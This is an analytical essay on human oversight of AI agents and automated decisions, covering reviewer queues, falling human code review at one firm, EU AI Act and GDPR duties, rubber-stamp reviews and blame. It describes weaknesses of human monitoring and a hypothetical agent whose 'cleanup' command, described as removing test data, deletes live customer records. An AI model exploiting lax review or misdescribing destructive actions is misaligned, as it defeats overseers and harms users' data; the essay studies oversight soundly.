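That finding does not show whether supervision took a lot of time or a little. Two interventions of 15 minutes each would add little to six hours of work, but OpenAI does not report how long the interventions took, or how many corrected a fault and how many merely answered a question. Some of the tasks without an intervention may also have needed one, since they may have succeeded with a flaw that nobody noticed. For a person running several agents, the timing of interventions matters as much as their number. If she can't predict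 when an agent will go wrong, she either checks on it regularly or discovers the problem late.

Even people who don't write code can no longer realistically read everything their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues found that doing so would take Anthropic's non-technical employees half their working week. Employees instead do what the report calls "meta-work", which includes monitoring chains of agents and building tools that show what agents are doing. This is also supervision, but a company that counts only hours of review would miss it. Both companies sell agents and are describing their own staff, so their figures indicate the effects of heavy use rather than what a typical firm should expect.

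### Why delay grows faster than the work

When several agents or several colleagues send work to the same reviewer, the work also has to wait. The simplest model of a queue gives the average time that an item spends waiting and under review:

*average time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)*

The service rate is the number of items the reviewer can handle in an hour, and the arrival rate is the number that reach her in an hour. Suppose she can handle 10 items an hour, or one every six minutes.

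| Items arriving per hour | Share of her time taken up | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 60 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 10 or more | All of it | Grows without limit |

Between the first row and the third, the work grows by 80% and the delay grows fivefold. At nine arrivals an hour, an item spends 54 of its 60 minutes waiting. The queue is long even though the reviewer is idle a tenth of the time, because work arrives unevenly and she can't save her idle minutes for the next rush. A manager who happens to see her idle may wrongly conclude that she has plenty of capacity.

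The formula assumes that one reviewer works without breaks and that items arrive one at a time, at random, and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that nobody withdraws an item because the wait is too long, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The result is a long-run average, so it is a poor guide to a single busy afternoon.

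In practice, delays can be longer or shorter than these assumptions imply. If 40 agents finish overnight, their work arrives in one batch and the average wait is longer. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average delay at nine arrivals an hour would fall from 60 minutes to 33, which is a good reason to ask agents for small changes of similar size. If two reviewers both know all of the code and share a queue of 18 items an hour, the average delay is about 32 minutes, compared with 60 if each has a separate queue of nine. Escalating only some cases to a person reduces delay the most, as long as the filter is good. Halving arrivals from nine an hour to 4.5 cuts the average to 11 minutes.

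The least realistic assumption is probably that the reviewer keeps to her pace. People under pressure speed up. If she spends three minutes on each item instead of six, she can handle 20 an hour, and at nine arrivals an hour the average time drops from 60 minutes to less than six. Anyone who judges the review process by its delays will think it has improved, even though she now spends half as long reading each item.

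### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at one software company when the volume of code rose this fast. It analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the paper does not name, makes customer support software and gave its developers AI tools with no spending limit. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

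The developers reached the target after ten months. In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase in the number of pull requests.

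AI's share of the doubling is less certain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. Reviewers had to handle the extra pull requests whatever the cause.

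Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. That left about twice as many pull requests for each reviewer. In the queue model, a reviewer who goes from 4.5 items an hour to nine sees the average delay rise from 11 minutes to an hour. The company avoided most of that delay by having people review less of the code:

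| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. At these shares, the number that drew a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, the number that a person approved without comment rose from about 50 to 146, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

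The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled. Such an approval doesn't prove carelessness, but if reviewers had been reading as closely as before, and the changes were about as good, the number of reviews with comments should have risen too.

Work that people examined properly still faced delays. Among pull requests that drew a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit (a saved set of code changes) to merge before volume rose sharply. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more of them skipped the wait for human review. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after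 adjusting for size.

### What a steady revert rate can show

The company's figures show no sudden rise in faults reaching users, despite so much less human review. The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it broke something) declined slightly. AI-authored pull requests were merged as often as others. The overall merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as a small drift, but the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%.

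They also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-authored work soon afterwards. Within a week of such a merge, the same developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other merges, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. People who use AI heavily seem to be busier in general, not just with repairs.

This is reasonable evidence that the company did not release a lot of obviously broken code. It is much weaker evidence about faults that take longer to appear. A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo the change rather than patch it. A loosened test would probably not lead to a revert for months. Agents also make patching easier, so developers may now patch what they would once have reverted. Bug-fix pull requests grew faster than any other kind,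 to 2.6 times their earlier number per developer. He and colleagues cannot tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones.

The number of reverts can also rise while their share of pull requests stays stable or falls. Reverts per developer grew by an estimated factor of 1.4, but their share fell because all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8. The count may matter more to customers, since they are affected by the number of outages.

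The revert rate might also stay steady if human reviewers were catching few faults to begin with. Suppose that two in every 100 changes are faulty and that reviewers catch 15% of the faults in the changes they review. Cutting human coverage from 89% to 68% then raises the number of faults released per 100 changes from 1.73 to 1.80, a 4% increase that would be too small to notice in a revert rate. If reviewers catch 60%, the number rises from 0.93 to 1.18, a 27% increase that would be much easier to see. The steady rate is therefore equally consistent with AI reviewers having successfully replaced people and with people having caught few faults before the change.

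The company could find out which by taking random samples of the pull requests that skipped human review and of those that people had approved, having people read both samples carefully, and comparing the fault rates.

The shift is also visible outside this company, but less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before the agents, to below 30%. These people therefore already waited for reviewers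 less than other developers did.

### How much of the extra code reaches users

A company can speed up coding and still deliver little more if the work then has to wait for people. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, including records of their AI use. They compared developers who adopted each generation of tools with similar developers who had not. By the time developers were using autonomous agents, their commits had risen by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%.

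The researchers found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. Review cannot explain the flat usage, because apps have already passed their reviews when they reach a marketplace. People have limited time for apps, and many of the new ones may not have been worth using.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between commits and releases to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25, where zero means not at all. If the two start out equally important and human effort stays fixed, the standard economic formula implies that doubling AI effort raises output by about 21%, and that no amount of AI effort can raise it by more than 26%.

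Such an estimate reflects other human tasks besides review. People also decide what to build, agree on it with colleagues and choose when to release it. Developers may also put more commits into each release than they used to, which would widen the gap even without a bottleneck. The estimate can't separate these causes, so it doesn't show how much an extra hour of review would be worth. A company could use its own records to get closer, by measuring how long finished changes wait for a reviewer and how much that wait shrinks when it adds a reviewer.

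## Human review as a legal duty and a source of blame

A company can cut back on human review that becomes too slow or expensive, unless a law requires it. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions about people that a machine makes alone. Neither law was written with coding agents in mind. The AI Act's duties depend largely on what a system is used for. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The same model could power both, but only the second use might fall under the oversight rules.

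### What the AI Act asks of a supervisor

Article 14 of the Act applies to the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, lists five things the design must enable a supervisor to do. Suppose a company uses an AI system to rank job applicants, and a recruiter supervises it.

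Under clause (a), she must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for faults. If it tends to give low scores to people who took time off to raise children, she needs to know this or be able to notice it. Under clause (b), she must be able to stay aware of automation bias, and under clause (c), to interpret the output correctly. For example, she should know whether a score of 62 means a 62% chance of doing the job well or only a place in the ranking.

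Clause (d) covers her power to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Clause (e) requires a "stop" button or something similar that halts the system in a safe state. A safe halt is simple for a system that only ranks people but harder for an agent that also sends the rejection letters, because if she stops it halfway, some applicants will already have theirs.

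The clause on automation bias is weaker than it looks because it only requires the provider to make awareness possible, and people who know about a bias can still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also describe an uneven division of responsibility between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider must help the recruiter stay aware of the bias, but her employer decides whether she reviews 20 or 200 applicants a day.

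All five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. But when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, nobody may act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

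The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, here the recruiter's employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. It must also keep any of the system's automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using such a system to help make decisions about them.

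None of this applies yet. The duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

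### When a person's part is only nominal

Article 22 of the GDPR, which is already in force, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

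The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person. If an employee clicks to confirm each refusal, the company can argue that the decision was not solely automated. The EU's data protection authorities try to prevent this with guidance that requires the review to be more than a "token gesture" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dealt with a related way around the rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) describes how a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data behind it, the company described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers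 made the decisions. The German court hearing her case saw a gap in the law. On SCHUFA's account, it would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it didn't have the details.

The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, and that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle even if nobody complains, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* The Court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). SCHUFA's score might therefore count as the decision even if a bank employee signed every refusal.

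But the ruling does not settle how much a reviewer has to do. A high rate of agreement with the scores is imperfect evidence that she does nothing, because if the scores were accurate, a careful bank employee who examined every file might also refuse almost everyone with a poor score. The high approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts was hard to interpret for the same reason.

The time a reviewer takes can be much better evidence. In 2023, ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, reported that the health insurer Cigna had a system that let doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Some of the denials may well have been correct, but nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' review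 can't have been the reason.

Cigna answered that it uses the technology to check billing codes for common, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster. It also said the check doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. According to The Hospitalist, two members suing Cigna in California allege that it failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Cigna's answer is partly persuasive, because comparing a code with a list may not require medical judgement. But if it doesn't, the doctor's signature only makes the result look like a medical decision. Patients can also still receive an unexpected bill for treatment they have already had.

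### Whether reviewers correct a biased system

Reviewers who take their time may still fail to correct a faulty system. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested this for hiring and lending in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes the experiment, and the Centre published its full report in January 2025.

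The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who did sums for five minutes and decided how much to repay of a loan that had tripled in value. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at each task. The "generic" models, which used gender and nationality among other details, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

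Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either unaided or with advice from one type of model. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told participants given a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair models than the discriminatory ones, and they barely followed either. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

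Yet the advice affected the results. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model they favoured men instead. They also discriminated against Italians with a generic model, and the fair models did not remove the nationality bias. Advice that people mostly ignored could still have this effect because a small push in the same direction on every choice shows up in the total, whereas people's individual reasons for choosing one applicant over another partly cancel out.

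Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight may not prevent discrimination. This is right when the comparison is with people working unaided. Compared with a generic model choosing alone, the professionals probably reduced discrimination against women, because they ignored so much of its advice. They also ignored useful advice, and most would have earned significantly more by following the model every time.

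The experiment differs from real hiring, where recruiters don't choose employees for their speed at sums and may meet the candidates. Still, the result complicates the AI Act's warning about automation bias, since these professionals overrode the machine too often, sometimes to suit their own prejudices. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants said they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers such guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases.

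### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight rules can make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. He surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found two flaws. The first is that people generally cannot perform the oversight the policies require. The second is that the policies, by assuming people can, lend legitimacy to systems that an agency might otherwise have had to repair or abandon. If critics object that an algorithm is unreliable, the agency can reply that an official always makes the final decision.

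Whether oversight does harm in this way depends on what the agency would have done without it. Suppose officials deciding 100,000 benefit claims make 5,000 mistakes, and an algorithm makes 8,000. A reviewer who catches 15% of the algorithm's mistakes, and never spoils a correct decision, reduces the total to 6,800. She spares 1,200 people a wrong decision compared with the algorithm alone. But if the agency would not have used the algorithm without her, the promise of review has led to 1,800 more mistakes than the officials made. If the algorithm alone made only 4,000 mistakes, the agency would be right to adopt it, and her review would reduce that number further.

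Green therefore wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it before the agency adopts it. Walter (2023) made a similar proposal for the draft AI Act. He wanted human oversight to be tested, and argued that nobody should rely on it if the tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse.

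Such a test is practical for common faults. An agency could plant about 100 wrong decisions among real ones and estimate its reviewers' catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. Rare and severe faults would be harder to test. For a fair comparison, the agency should also test the officials whom the algorithm and its reviewer replace, because those officials may never have passed any test either.

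The best reply to Green is that a reviewer is useful for more than catching faults on her own. Dan Leiva, a consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, wants companies to name someone who is responsible for a decision and can halt the process without being punished. A person can also consider circumstances that the data leave out. In its case study of credit lending, HIIG, a Berlin research institute, calls human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. For instance, a loan officer may learn that an applicant's income fell last year only because she was on parental leave.

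A named reviewer also gives people someone to appeal to. This could matter even if she catches few errors on her own, because people who appeal usually say what went wrong, and checking a specific complaint is much easier than finding a fault unaided. A reviewer who would overlook a wrong diagnosis code among 500 claims can probably confirm the error when the patient points it out.

But few people appeal. American insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, or roughly 98,000, according to federal data reported by OPB, a public broadcaster. If one denial in 20 was wrong, appeals could have corrected at most 4% of the wrong ones.

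This reply shows that a person with real authority is worth having, especially for appeals, but not that having a person confirm every decision makes a bad algorithm acceptable, which is the claim Green disputes. An agency could appoint someone to hear appeals and still have to show that its routine reviewers catch enough faults before it relies on them.

### Who takes the blame

When something goes wrong, a named reviewer is also an easy person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

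The Tempe crash is a partial example. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber. She was at fault for watching a show instead of the road, but she had not chosen to delay the car's braking or to have one operator in the car instead of two.

Someone who approves an agent's actions can end up in the same position. Suppose an agent asks a programmer to let it run "python cleanup.py", which it describes as "Remove old test data", and she approves. The script deletes customer records because her employer had given the agent a password that also opened the live database. The log shows that she approved the command, and when. An investigator who looks only at that entry will see that the agent asked, she said yes, and the records disappeared.

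How much blame she deserves depends on what she could have known and done. If the prompt named the live database and she approved without reading it, part of the fault is hers. If she could have learned this only by opening the script and tracing the password, her employer and the company that designed the prompt had more control over the outcome than she did. It also matters whether another competent person would have stopped the command. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. If her employer dismisses her and changes nothing else, her replacement will probably make the same mistake.

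Mitchell and colleagues note that AI products routinely carry notices telling users to double-check the output, but that the means to do so effectively are "virtually absent". These notices may also help the company later, because it can say it warned users.

Article 26 could give some protection to employees who supervise a high-risk system. An employer that never provided the training, authority or support the law requires has breached its own duty and cannot easily blame the employee alone. But this protection does not cover a programmer whose coding agent is not high-risk. Whether she is responsible for the loss depends on her contract and national law.

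### Whether the law should require approval

Requiring a person to approve everything an agent does would make that person nominally responsible for every action without making them any better at judging it. Anthropic opposed such rules in its February 2026 study of how people use agents, where it argued that they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wanted regulators to ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

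Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since agents that run without stopping are more useful to its customers and use more of what it sells. But decades of research by others on how people watch for rare targets over long periods, as well as Anthropic's own data, suggest that people asked to approve hundreds of harmless actions will miss many of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic's alternative would be hard for an inspector to enforce, because almost any company can claim that its staff are in a position to intervene and point to a stop button, even if nobody has ever pressed it. IAPP reports that many companies that have to document human oversight under Article 26 point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

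An inspector can check a fixed duty much more easily, for example by seeing whether two people confirmed an identification or whether the logs go back six months. Fixed duties also help the reviewer. If her manager tells her to hurry, she can refuse to skip a step the law requires, but she would find it difficult to refuse an order to be a little less thorough. However, an inspector cannot tell from two signatures whether the second person examined the evidence or just agreed with the first.

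EU law is closer to Anthropic's position than it might seem. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand, override and stop a system, but it does not require them to approve each action. The rule on remote identification applies to only one kind of decision, where a mistake could lead the police to the wrong person. The disagreement is therefore about which actions, if any, should have a fixed rule.

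The best candidates for mandatory human approval are actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting live records or sending money to a stranger. Some companies already do something similar. TechTarget reports that some agents at the technology firm Cognizant cannot complete a transaction without human sign-off, based on criteria such as legal review, regulation or ethics. A law that listed a few irreversible actions would give inspectors something definite to check and let agents run tests without asking.

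The law could also require companies to record how long each approval took. An inspector with such records would have immediately noticed an average of 1.2 seconds. Longer times would prove less, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, so a company should also have to plant faults and report how many its reviewers caught and how many harmless actions they refused. That would be a fixed duty too, and it would give regulators evidence from companies that don't sell the agents on Anthropic's claim that approval may not make anyone safer.
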